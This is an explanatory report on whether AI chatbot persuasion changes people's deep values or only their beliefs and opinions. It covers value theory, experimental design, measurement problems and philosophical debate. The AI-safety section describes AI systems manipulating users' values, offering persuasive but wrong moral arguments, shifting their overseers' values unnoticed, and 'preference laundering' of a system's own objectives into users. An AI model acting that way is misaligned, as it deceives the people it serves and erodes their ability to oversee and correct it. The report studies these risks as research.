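# Whether AI persuasion changes deep values or only beliefs and opinions

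## Beliefs, attitudes, values and identity

AI persuasion means changing people's minds through AI-generated text or speech. Most research on it concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Conversations with these models have shifted what people believe about conspiracy theories, which policies they favour and how wrong they think certain acts are, and some of the shifts lasted for weeks. It is much less clear whether the conversations also change what people want for its own sake, their moral principles or their sense of who they are.

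An invented case shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI persuasion has changed someone's values or only their beliefs and opinions. Ruth drives to her job at a city hospital and opposes a plan to charge drivers for entering the city centre. One evening she discusses the plan with a chatbot for twenty minutes. The next day she tells a pollster that she is in favour of it.

Ruth would give the pollster the same answer in any of four cases. She may have thought the charge would do nothing about traffic until the chatbot told her about cities where traffic fell. She may have learned nothing she would call a fact, but feel warmer towards the plan. She may have come to care more about the children who breathe the exhaust and less about her own convenience, in which case she will soon start deciding other things differently too. Or she may have stopped thinking of herself as a motorist and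 started thinking of herself as an environmentalist, and environmentalists support the charge.

### What changed in Ruth

The first Ruth changed a belief, which is something a person takes to be true. The belief that the charge will cut traffic, for example, is right or wrong regardless of how Ruth feels about it.

An attitude is how far a person is for or against a particular thing. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) gives a mosquito in the bedroom and capitalism as examples of things people have attitudes towards. Beliefs influence attitudes, but the two do not always align. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) contrasts the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than citizens, which evidence can settle, with the complaint that there is too much immigration, which may draw on a sense of fairness, scarcity or national identity. In Goel's experiment, people talked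 with ChatGPT for about five minutes about a false or unsupported belief, and 29% of them switched to a more accurate one. Some, for instance, stopped believing that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Goel considers it an open question whether the same method would change attitudes rooted in identity or values.

A value is a general goal that guides a person's choices across many situations. Someone who values security, for example, might buy insurance, stay in a steady job and vote for more police. Unlike an attitude, a value has no particular object. Hanel and colleagues add that values matter more than attitudes to how people see themselves.

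People value some things only for what those things bring. In 1973, the psychologist Milton Rokeach made this idea part of a theory, which Steinert (2023) summarizes in *Psychology and Value*. Rokeach listed 36 values that he took to be universal. Half are terminal values, which are desirable end-states such as self-respect or pleasure. The other half are instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as politeness or courage, that serve as means to those ends.

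Rokeach's lists sort values by name, though, and the name doesn't show why someone wants the thing. Two people can both want money, one to keep his family safe and the other just to be rich. So "terminal value" is best kept for whatever a particular person wants for its own sake. If Ruth cares about clean air only because her grandson has asthma, learning a new fact about asthma could end her interest in clean air. To an observer, she would seem to have lost one of her values, even though her terminal value, her grandson's health, hadn't changed.

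Identity means the groups and roles by which people define themselves, such as nurse, Catholic, grandmother or motorist. In Rokeach's theory, as Steinert describes it, personality is a set of rings, with a person's beliefs about themselves at the centre, values in the next ring, and attitudes and beliefs about the outside world further out. In these terms, this report's question is roughly whether a chatbot that changes the outer rings also changes the inner ones.

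### Values as a ranking

Most psychologists now use Shalom Schwartz's account of values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz rejects Rokeach's view that modes of conduct are also values in their own right, and finds no support for it. The ten basic values are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), tradition, conformity and security.

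Nearly everyone cares about most of these values to some degree, but people rank them differently. Schwartz calls these rankings value priorities, and they matter because almost any choice favors some values over others. In his example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while working against hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Someone who skips church may still value tradition but rank it below other values.

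The ten values also form a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Steinert reports that when one value becomes more important to someone, the values next to it tend to become more important too, and those opposite tend to become less so. When security rises, for example, tradition usually rises too and hedonism falls. So if a conversation changes someone's value priorities, the effects should also appear in parts of their life that the conversation didn't cover.

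*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives an example of how a chatbot might influence a person's ranking of values without arguing for anything. Someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner wants to stay. The person asks a chatbot what to consider. It lists considerations on both sides and leaves the choice to them, but dwells on the career. Personal advancement may now matter more to them than before, even though the chatbot recommended nothing. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's broad ranking, which usually changes slowly, over years, from the priorities active during a particular decision, which shift easily with context. A chatbot could change those priorities without changing the broad ranking.

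It is therefore risky to infer someone's values from their attitudes, and Schwartz explicitly warns against it, because several values can lie behind any one attitude. A person who picks free speech as the most important goal for the country is most likely tolerant and open-minded, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears what the government will do to the group. Hanel and colleagues note that the two camps on abortion appeal to different values, one to freedom and the other to the sanctity of life. People can also understand the same value differently. When researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for situations that involve equality, some thought of treating all one's children alike, some of equal pay for women and some of abolishing racism.

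In a fifth case, Ruth has always valued fairness but had never connected it with a traffic charge until the chatbot pointed out that people without cars breathe the fumes too. Her attitude to the charge reversed, but her values did not change.

### One verdict or a principle

The same distinction applies to morality. A moral judgment is a verdict on whether a particular act is right or wrong, such as "my colleague shouldn't have padded that expense claim." A moral commitment is a general moral principle that a person holds to across cases, even when doing so requires some sacrifice. Someone committed to honesty condemns the padded claim and also admits their own mistakes, even when that means losing a promotion.

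Researchers do not always distinguish values from beliefs and attitudes. Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that chatbots changed people's "core moral values" for at least two weeks. Participants rated how immoral particular acts were. Two weeks is a long time for an effect of this kind, but a rating of one act can change for several reasons. The person may see the facts of the case differently (such as whether anyone was hurt), may have become stricter about what counts as "very" immoral, or may have changed a principle. Only a change of principle should carry over to new cases, and to cases where acting on it requires a sacrifice.

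Moral conviction, the sense that one's attitude on an issue is a matter of fundamental right and wrong, is the closest thing to a moral commitment that psychologists have studied at length. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, Novak and Skitka (2025) describe three people who all want marijuana to be legal. The first enjoys using it, the second goes along because many other states have legalized it, and the third sees legalization as morally right, as plainly as 2 + 2 = 4. The first would probably not end a friendship over the issue, but the third is much less tolerant of people who disagree. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, people treat such convictions as standards for everyone and resist weighing them against costs and benefits.

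*The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions* cites research in which people with strong moral convictions about Wal-Mart's business practices paid more for consumer goods. Novak and Skitka also recount an experiment in which students stated their position on torturing terrorism suspects and then, at least a day later, joined an online discussion where every other "member" took a different position. Students with stronger moral convictions were better at resisting the group's influence.

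Novak and Skitka cite earlier research finding that people see giving up their moral beliefs as something like ceasing to be themselves. In their own three studies, with 320, 364 and 300 participants, moral conviction was independently associated with the feeling that an attitude expressed one's personal identity, meaning one's core self and conscience, but not with the feeling that it expressed membership of a group. These are correlations between self-reports, so they don't show that changing a conviction would change the self. A moral conviction is also still an attitude about a particular issue, such as marijuana, and may or may not express a general principle.

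This report groups terminal values, moral commitments and identity together as "deep values" because they are central to who a person is, and many beliefs and attitudes depend on them.

### Why the difference matters

Suppose the chatbot lied to the first Ruth, and traffic in those other cities never fell. She still wants less traffic, as she did before the conversation, so the real figures would give her a reason to change her mind back. She may resist, as people often do when a belief is tied to their politics, but she is wrong by a standard she accepts, and most people who learn that someone has fooled them want to be corrected.

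Now suppose the chatbot changed what she wants. Checking traffic figures won't reveal a mistake, because she isn't mistaken about traffic. If she looks back on her old self, she judges it by her new goals and may find it rather selfish, and the change feels to her like growing up.

Maybe it was. Education and emigration also change people's values, and few of those people want their old values back. Ruth could still come to object, though. If she learned that a company had designed the chatbot to steer her, she might resent how her value changed even while still holding it. But she would be objecting to the method, and better facts about the traffic charge wouldn't lead her to that objection.

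*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants respect their users' agency, scores how they handle facts separately from how they handle values. An assistant loses points if it doesn't correct a user's false statement, or if it offers unrequested counterarguments to a value the user has stated.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, looks for cases where an AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". This is the right concern, but identifying these cases requires knowing which values were authentic, and a transcript of one chat may be weak evidence of that. The study's grading scheme counts correcting factual errors as one way for an AI to resist such distortion, but corrections help mainly when the new moral judgment rests on a factual error.

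The question also matters to people who work on AI safety, because much of their field tries to build AI that does what people want, which works best if those wants don't change while the AI is working. Wei Dai, who wrote several of the posts in the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* collection, has argued since about 2018 that they may change. An AI that sincerely tries to help could offer its users temptations they can't resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people could use AI to do the same on purpose, and Dai thinks the attacker has the easier job, because it is simple to check whether the target has been persuaded but hard to tell manipulation from honest discussion. If a powerful AI shifts the values of the people who direct it, it will keep obeying their orders and nothing will look wrong. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather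 Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a slower, commercial version called "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of its users' preferences after long use. These arguments are about what could happen, and experiments are needed to find out whether anything like it does.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Ruth's case alone proves very little. She might have read a newspaper on the way to work, or told the pollster what she thought the pollster wanted to hear. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers need many people like Ruth, and they need to know how those people would have answered without using it.

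Say they recruit a thousand people and ask each to rate the traffic charge from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. One group talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge. The other, the control group, has a conversation of the same length with the same chatbot about something unrelated, such as gardening. Afterwards everybody rates the charge again.

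Suppose the average in the first group goes from 40 to 52, and in the control group from 40 to 42. The effect of the argument is the difference between the two changes:

(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 points.

Random assignment justifies subtracting the control group's result from the treatment group's. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Both groups also answer the same question twice and spend ten minutes with a chatbot, so the subtraction removes the effects of doing so and leaves the effect of the argument.

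Then comes the follow-up. Two weeks later the researchers ask both groups once more, and if the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 5, persistence is 50%. (If many people have dropped out by then, and more from one group than from the other, the comparison gets shaky.)

Study designs vary, and the meaning of a result depends on the choice of control group. Teng and colleagues had a chatbot push one group toward stricter moral judgments and another toward more lenient ones, and they also included a control group. They collected ratings three times, the last 14 days later. Pushing in both directions is useful because if simply talking about morality with a machine made everyone harsher, both groups would shift the same way.

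Rahman and colleagues isolated the effect of conversation by having some participants talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini while a control group read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. The 200 participants were advising people with real dilemmas. They answered questions about their own values before the conversation, right after it, and again after one more dilemma without AI. The last measurement can show whether an effect fades almost immediately, but not whether it would last a week.

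A well-run experiment of this kind establishes that the conversation changed people's answers, but the kind of change it can identify depends on what the researchers asked. If they asked only about the traffic charge, they measured an attitude, and any of the five Ruths could have produced the result. To tell the Ruths apart, researchers have to ask about values directly, then check whether the new answers persist in other situations and when acting on them requires a sacrifice.

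## How values are measured and how real change is told from noise

Researchers can't observe values directly, so they use questionnaires, and people's answers change for many reasons. People change their minds overnight and change them back, and they like to please whoever is asking. Some never had a view and make one up on the spot. To establish that a chatbot changed someone's values, researchers need to ask questions that measure values and not just opinions, and must show that the person's answers changed more than they would have without the chatbot.

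### Asking people what they value

Rokeach asked respondents to rank 18 terminal values by their importance as guiding principles in life, then to rank 18 instrumental values the same way. Respondents can't put every value first, but their rankings don't show how much more one value matters to them than another. Someone who slightly prefers freedom to equality can give the same ranking as someone who would readily give up equality for freedom.

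Schwartz's later questionnaires use ratings. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four of them. The most detailed is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which has 57 one-sentence portraits of a person, like "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." Respondents rate each portrait on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The idea is that people can recognize their values in someone else even if they have never put them into words.

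The questionnaire measures 19 values with three portraits each, and most people finish it in four to eight minutes. The 19 values are subdivisions of Schwartz's original ten. Universalism, for instance, is split into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and care for nature. Reliability, meaning how well the answers to portraits of the same value agree with each other, averages 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it is only 0.48 for the least reliable value.

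The portraits don't mention a setting such as work or family, because a value is supposed to apply in every setting. But someone who fills in the questionnaire right after discussing a job offer may well answer with that offer in mind.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items on five areas of morality: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For some items, people say how relevant a consideration, such as whether anyone suffered, is to deciding whether something is wrong. For others, they agree or disagree with a moral statement, such as that children should learn to respect authority. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fitted them much better once it allowed for the two kinds of item, so the form of the question affects the answer. A chatbot user who starts to call fairness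 more relevant but makes the same moral judgements as before may have changed only how they talk about morality.

This questionnaire comes closer to moral commitments than a verdict on one act does, but agreeing with a principle on a form costs nothing.

The psychologist Linda Skitka measures moral conviction issue by issue. People state their position on an issue such as abortion, then rate how far it reflects their core moral beliefs or sense of fundamental right and wrong. Opponents and supporters of abortion can both get the top score. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that such attitudes differ in kind from attitudes that are merely strong. These questions can therefore detect a change that an ordinary opinion question would miss. For example, Ruth might mildly favour the traffic charge before her conversation and still favour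 it afterwards, but now think that opposing it is wicked.

Other researchers infer values from patterns in people's moral judgments. Process dissociation, for example, uses sets of moral dilemmas to separate a person's aversion to causing harm from their concern for outcomes.

None of these methods establishes why a person wants something, so they can't show whether a value is terminal. Ruth may say that a woman who cares for nature is very much like her, even if she cares only about her grandson's lungs. To find out, someone would have to ask Ruth whether she would still mind dirty air if his asthma went away.

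### Subtracting each person's average

Unlike rankings, ratings are affected by differences in how people use the scale. As Rahman and colleagues point out, someone who rates every value 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every value 3. Schwartz corrects for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all their scores. The resulting scores show how important each value is to that person relative to the others.

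The subtraction has a side effect. Take an invented respondent and, to keep it short, only four values:

| Value | Rating before | Minus average (4) | Rating after | Minus average (4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5 | +1 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Caring for friends | 5 | +1 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Achievement | 3 | −1 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Pleasure | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1.5 |

The respondent changed only the achievement rating, but the other three scores each fell by half a point. Security did fall relative to achievement, since it used to score higher and now ties with it, but it would be wrong to report that this person cares less about security than before. Rahman and colleagues therefore report the raw ratings too.

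When achievement rises, the arithmetic lowers all the other values by the same amount. Schwartz's circle implies an uneven pattern, in which the values opposite achievement fall the most and its neighbours may even rise. *The Structure of Value Change* found that uneven pattern in four studies that followed people over time. So if a chatbot study reports that one value rose and the rest fell evenly, the fall may just be a result of the arithmetic.

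Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that people who rate everything low may live less by values of any kind, rather than just having a habit of choosing low numbers. If so, subtracting each person's average rating could hide a worrying change. A user who went from rating every value 5 to rating every value 3 after a year with a chatbot would show no change after the subtraction.

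For their chatbot experiment, Rahman and colleagues also condensed the scores into a single personal-focus score, which compares a person's concern for their own interests with their concern for others and for the social order. They split the 57 portraits into three sets of 19 so that no one would rate the same portrait twice and repeat an earlier answer from memory. In a trial with 100 people, scores from each set correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the whole questionnaire, but the sets differed by as much as 0.37 points on the six-point scale for some groups of values. The researchers varied the order of the sets because that difference could have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbot if everyone had answered them in the same order.

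### How much people change without a chatbot

The best evidence on ordinary change comes from panel studies, in which interviewers ask the same people the same questions several times over several years. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a panel study that followed American voters for four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 were on the same side when asked again two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

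People's first and second answers predicted their third answers equally well. If a lot of Americans had been changing their minds, the second answers should have predicted the third better, because they were more recent. Converse concluded that a core of people hold firm opinions on any given issue, while nearly everyone else answers more or less at random. If a share *s* of people never move and the rest flip a coin, the share who land on the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. That equals 13/20 when *s* is 0.3, so only three people in ten would have a real opinion.

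The idea fitted one question almost perfectly, on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, but it fitted the others less well. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, which re-examined the same panel, rejects the idea because people can have an attitude and still give different answers over time. Converse found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers about it. Loyalty to a party was far steadier than any policy opinion, which he thought ironic, since parties are supposed to exist for the sake of policies.

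When AI persuasion produces big shifts in opinion on obscure policies, the shifts are less impressive than they look, because many of the participants may have had no attitude until the chatbot gave them one.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned Converse's clue into a general method. They compared two accounts of how someone arrives at an answer *y* at time *t*:

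Active updating: *y*(t) = *y*(t − 1) + new influences

Settled dispositions: *y*(t) = *U* + passing influences

In the updating account, whatever moves a person becomes part of their new starting point. In the settled dispositions account, each person has a fixed baseline *U*, and events push them off it only for a while. Suppose someone rates a policy 40 in 2008 and 60 in 2010. The best guess for their 2012 rating is 60 if people update, and 50, the average of the two ratings, if they have settled dispositions.

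Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, using people who had answered three times over four years. They found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the questions, about 40%, and little on the rest. One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those gave their new answer again in the third. If nobody had really changed, about half of the switchers, 129, would still have repeated their new answer. The difference is 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

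The exceptions included all six questions on gay rights, which showed lasting change in years when political leaders were also changing their positions. People under 30 updated their views more on some issues. Changes in churchgoing, party membership and socializing in bars also tended to last, probably because a new congregation or circle of friends helps sustain them. A private conversation with a chatbot does not by itself provide that social support.

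The method can't separate a careless answer from a sincere change of mind that lasted a month, and it would miss a shift that moved everybody equally. Other research offers more evidence of change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes and values do change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and finds that change within people is common but usually small. These results conflict less than they seem to, since four years may be too short to catch many people getting married or emigrating.

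Studies of values also find slow change. Smallenbroek and colleagues, in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), followed 242 German peace activists and sympathizers from an average age of 28 to 46. The importance they gave to conservation, which combines security, conformity and tradition, rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. Openness to change fell in their thirties and then recovered. Smallenbroek and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that values are fixed by early adulthood, and they also found change in a representative German sample. But the rise in conservation, the largest rise in the activist group, was less than 0.4 standard deviations over 18 years. If a chatbot study reports a shift of that size after ten minutes, it has either found an unusually fast change in values or measured something that changes more easily than a person's general priorities.

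Young people's values are less settled. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people who were 20 to 28 at the start. Their scores at two interviews four years apart had a correlation of 0.69 on average, rising to 0.77 over the next four years. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel found correlations of only 0.30 to 0.56 over three years. If chatbots change values, experiments on adults may understate the effect on teenagers.

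### Beliefs multiplied by values

A simple formula, which psychologists call the expectancy-value model, shows why an attitude on its own reveals so little. A person's attitude to something is the sum, over all the consequences they expect from it, of how likely they think each one is and how good or bad they would find it:

attitude = sum of (belief × value)

"Value" here means how much worth a person places on one consequence. This is narrower than a general goal like security, but it depends on such goals.

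Tom and Maria both oppose a new tax on petrol. Each thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it will clean up the air, which they value at +3, and a 0.8 chance that it will hurt poor families, which they value at −4. Their attitude is

(0.6 × 3) + (0.8 × −4) = 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4.

Tom's chatbot tells him that poor families will get a refund, and his belief that the tax will hurt them drops from 0.8 to 0.3. His attitude becomes 1.8 − (0.3 × 4) = +0.6. Maria's chatbot leaves her belief at 0.8 but makes her mind the harm less, so she values it at −1.5 instead of −4. Her attitude becomes 1.8 − (0.8 × 1.5) = +0.6. A pollster would record the same switch from opposing the tax to supporting it, though Maria's is much more disturbing because her values changed.

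Now the city proposes a higher charge for water, which neither of them has discussed with a chatbot. Both think there is a 0.5 chance that it will save water, which they value at +3, and a 0.5 chance that it will hurt poor families. Tom still values that harm at −4, so his attitude is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Maria now values it at −1.5, so hers is 1.5 − 0.75 = +0.75. Her weaker concern for poor families affects her attitude to the new charge, while Tom's new belief about refunds doesn't affect his because it is only about the petrol tax.

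The change may spread to other issues, though. Tom could conclude that governments generally compensate the poor, and lower his estimate of harm from the water charge to 0.2. His attitude toward the charge would then be 1.5 − 0.8 = +0.7, almost the same as Maria's, even though his values hadn't changed. So a change that spreads to new issues counts as evidence about values only if the researchers also ask what people believe about those issues.

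The formula also covers the case where Ruth had never connected fairness with traffic. The chatbot gave her a new consequence to consider, which added a term to her sum.

### Pleasing the researcher

A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because participants sense what the researcher expects. Someone who spends ten minutes reading arguments for the traffic charge and is then asked about it again can guess what the study is about, and some participants will give the answer they think the researcher wants. If three in ten participants add 10 points to their rating out of politeness, the group's average rises by 3 points even though nobody has changed their mind.

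A control group that chats about gardening doesn't remove the effect of participants guessing what answer is wanted, because people in that group have no reason to guess that anyone wants them to like the traffic charge. Adding a second chatbot that argues against the charge doesn't help either, because its users can guess what is wanted of them just as easily.

Researchers can make it harder for participants to guess what a study is measuring. Rahman and colleagues told participants that their study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed only at the end that it was about changes in values. A follow-up that looks like an unrelated survey from someone else would hide the purpose better. Researchers can also measure behaviour, such as whether participants give up real money, since few people will do that just to please a stranger.

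Being in a study can also hide a real change. Kiley and Vaisey note that people may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent, even after changing their minds.

### Regression to the mean

People's answers can shift between surveys even when their values haven't changed. Suppose people rate how wrong it is to break a promise on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average is 6. Someone who answers 7.5 probably takes promises more seriously than most, but they may also have been in a stern mood or remembered a friend who let them down last week. Such temporary influences are more likely to have raised a high rating than lowered it, and they probably won't recur, so the person's next rating is likely to be closer to the average.

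How much of the gap from the average remains next time depends on the reliability of the measure, which in this calculation is the share of the differences between people's ratings that is stable and not momentary. If reliability is 0.8, the expected second rating is

6 + 0.8 × (7.5 − 6) = 7.2.

The rating falls by 0.3 points although nobody has tried to influence anyone. With a reliability of 0.48, it would fall to 6.72.

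Regression to the mean can easily distort the results of a study that recruits only people with strong views. If everyone starts at around 7.5 and a chatbot then argues for leniency, the first 0.3 points of the fall would have happened without it. A control group with equally strong views corrects for this, because its scores drift back by the same amount. The mistake can return if someone later looks only at the people who used the chatbot and reports that those with the most extreme views moved the most, since they would have done so without the chatbot.

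### Five tests

There is no agreed procedure for telling a change of deep values from a change of opinion. The five tests below are this report's own yardstick, and they follow from the problems above:

1. The change lasts for weeks.
2. It appears on issues that the conversation never touched.
3. It survives correction of the facts that the chatbot supplied.
4. It shows in behaviour that costs the person something.
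5. It is larger than noise and demand effects would produce.

All the other requirements depend on the last one, because an effect caused by politeness or regression to the mean isn't a change in values or even opinions. Researchers can meet it by using a suitable control group and hiding the study's purpose well from participants.

The main ways to tell a change in values from a change in beliefs are to ask about new issues and to correct false claims. The water charge shows how a new issue can help. For a correction, suppose a researcher tells Tom and Maria that there will be no refund after all. Tom's belief goes back up to 0.8 and his attitude returns to −1.4, while Maria, who never relied on the refund, stays at +0.6. Real people's responses are less clear, because some keep an attitude after its basis has gone, out of pride or because they have since found other reasons for it. A new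 value can also begin with a false claim. Someone who starts to care about fish because of an invented study about their pain may stop caring after learning that it was false, even though the caring was genuine.

Making a sacrifice mainly shows that a person means what they say. If Ruth sells her car, she wasn't just being polite to the pollster. But Tom might donate to the campaign for the petrol tax without any change in his values, because he now believes the tax won't hurt anyone. A sacrifice is better evidence about values when the person's beliefs about what it will achieve have stayed the same.

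Requiring a change to last for weeks is a modest standard. It rules out a priority that was active only while the conversation was fresh, but it cannot by itself show that a value changed, because corrected beliefs can last as long. A third measurement helps to separate a new baseline from a temporary shift, as in Kiley and Vaisey's comparison. Following people for years would be better. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, propose using value questionnaires to follow chatbot users over long periods, but they note that controlled studies typically run for weeks, that participants drop out, and that people who know their chats are being recorded may behave differently. No chatbot experiment could meet a requirement close to the 18 years that Smallenbroek and colleagues had, because ChatGPT only came out in 2022.

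## Whether argument can change what people ultimately want

Long before there were chatbots, philosophers and psychologists disagreed about whether talk can change people's values. Their theories lead to different predictions about what a chatbot could do.

### Reason and desire

The best-known argument that reasoning can't create new terminal values comes from David Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume describes two kinds of reasoning, one that works out how ideas relate to each other, as in arithmetic, and one that works out what causes what. He argues that neither kind moves people to act unless they already care about something it bears on. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and he wouldn't care about the total without some such aim.

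Hume also argues that a desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world, so no fact can show it to be false. It can go wrong only by resting on a false belief about what exists or about how to get what one wants. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't, but he still likes delicious things.

On this view, argument could have changed Tom, who came to support the petrol tax when he heard about the refunds, but argument alone could not have been what made Maria care less about harm to poor families.

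Many desires could, like the desire for the fruit, depend on a belief. Suppose Daniel prays every morning, gives a tenth of his income to his church and refuses to work on Sundays because he believes that God commands it. A chatbot convinces him that there is no God. Within a year he has stopped doing all three and lost most of his friends. If he ultimately wanted to do what is right, he still wants that, and only a belief has changed. But the change has lasted, spread to matters the conversation never touched and led to serious personal losses, so it passes most of the tests for a change of deep values. Correcting the facts could show that only a belief had changed, but nobody can look up whether God exists. Daniel has also stopped thinking of himself as a Christian. So even if Hume is right about terminal values, a change of belief can change someone's identity.

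The philosopher Bernard Williams developed Hume's argument in *Internal and external reasons*, which holds that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with a motive they already have. Williams discusses a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that Owen's reasoning would have to start from motives he already has, so if it could lead him to want to join, he had a reason to join all along. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams (1998), Kant took the opposite view, that knowing something is right is enough to give a person a reason to do it.

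Williams leaves more room for persuasion than this suggests. He counts loyalties, emotional habits and personal projects as motives, and he thinks deliberation can add or remove them. People may lose a desire when they vividly imagine satisfying it, perhaps with someone else's encouragement, and imagination can also create new desires. He grants that the family's moving rhetoric might persuade Owen, though he wouldn't say that Owen had reasoned correctly. So his argument limits what facts and logic can do, but a chatbot can also persuade people through stories, flattery and repetition.

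Williams's view is hard to test because, once imagination is allowed for, almost any new desire can be traced afterwards to something the person already cared about. Hume's version is easier to test. If a purely factual message changes people's attitudes by more than their new beliefs can explain, that is some evidence against it.

### Values that people haven't settled

Deliberation can also settle what would satisfy a vague desire. Williams gives the example of someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would count as one.

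The same can happen with more important things. Imagine a woman who wants to be a good mother but has never decided whether good mothers push their children or leave them alone. If a chatbot assumes that good mothers push, she can accept that answer without giving anything up. She may come to want her daughter's success at school for its own sake. If the chatbot made no false claims, there is nothing to correct, and she would probably say she had always felt this way.

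Many values may be open to change by argument. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that people widely share values but rarely question them, so they have few arguments for them. In one of their experiments, simply analysing the reasons for a value changed it. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, report that many later experiments found the same effect, but not for values that people already had good arguments for. They expect most changes from a single event to be temporary, because people soon stop thinking about their values and go back to acting on the old ones.

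If unsettled values are the easiest to influence, a chatbot should have much more effect on people who have never thought about a value than on people who have. A study that reports only the average effect would not show this difference.

### Reflection, practice and experience

People can also revise their values by trying to make them consistent. In what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and adjusts either one until they fit together. Suppose Ruth believes that people should pay for the harm they cause, but also that she should be able to drive into the city for free. If she notices the conflict, she could accept a charge for driving or weaken the principle.

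The philosopher Michael Smith goes further and says that systematic reasoning of this kind can destroy old desires and create new ones that don't derive from any earlier desire. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, quotes him but objects that deciding one ought to value something is different from valuing it. A woman may conclude that, as a feminist, she ought to care about political activism, and still be indifferent to it. Similarly, a chatbot in an experiment could lead people to rate a value higher on a questionnaire by pointing out inconsistencies, without making them want anything new.

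Callard thinks people acquire new values through aspiration, which means working to value something they don't yet fully appreciate. One of her examples is a student who wants to love classical music for its own sake but still has to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she argues that such a student's reasons aren't the kind Williams described, because the student is trying to learn a new value, not satisfy the ones she already has. Parents, teachers and lovers can help, but usually only if the learner takes part.

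Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, replies that ordinary desires can explain these cases. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors and having time to clear his mind. He kept at it, running became easier, and he came to love it for itself. His example supports Williams, since the new desire grew out of old ones, but it also shows how argument can lead to a new terminal value indirectly. A chatbot might persuade someone to run for his health, which changes only his choice of means, and after a year of practice he might run for its own sake.

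Experience can change people faster. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, compares becoming a parent to becoming a vampire. Nobody can know beforehand what either is like, even from descriptions or other people's testimony, and either may permanently change what a person cares about. If Paul is right, a chatbot can't give someone a parent's values by describing parenthood, but it might persuade them to have a child. Bardi and Goodwin cite a two-year study of Australia's general population in which people who went through more life-changing events also changed their values more. This fits Paul's view, but the change may have come from the new duties and company that followed these events rather than from how the experiences felt.

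### Intuition and friends

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that reasons have much influence even on ordinary moral judgments. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001), he describes a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, try another reason, and often end up saying they just know it's wrong.

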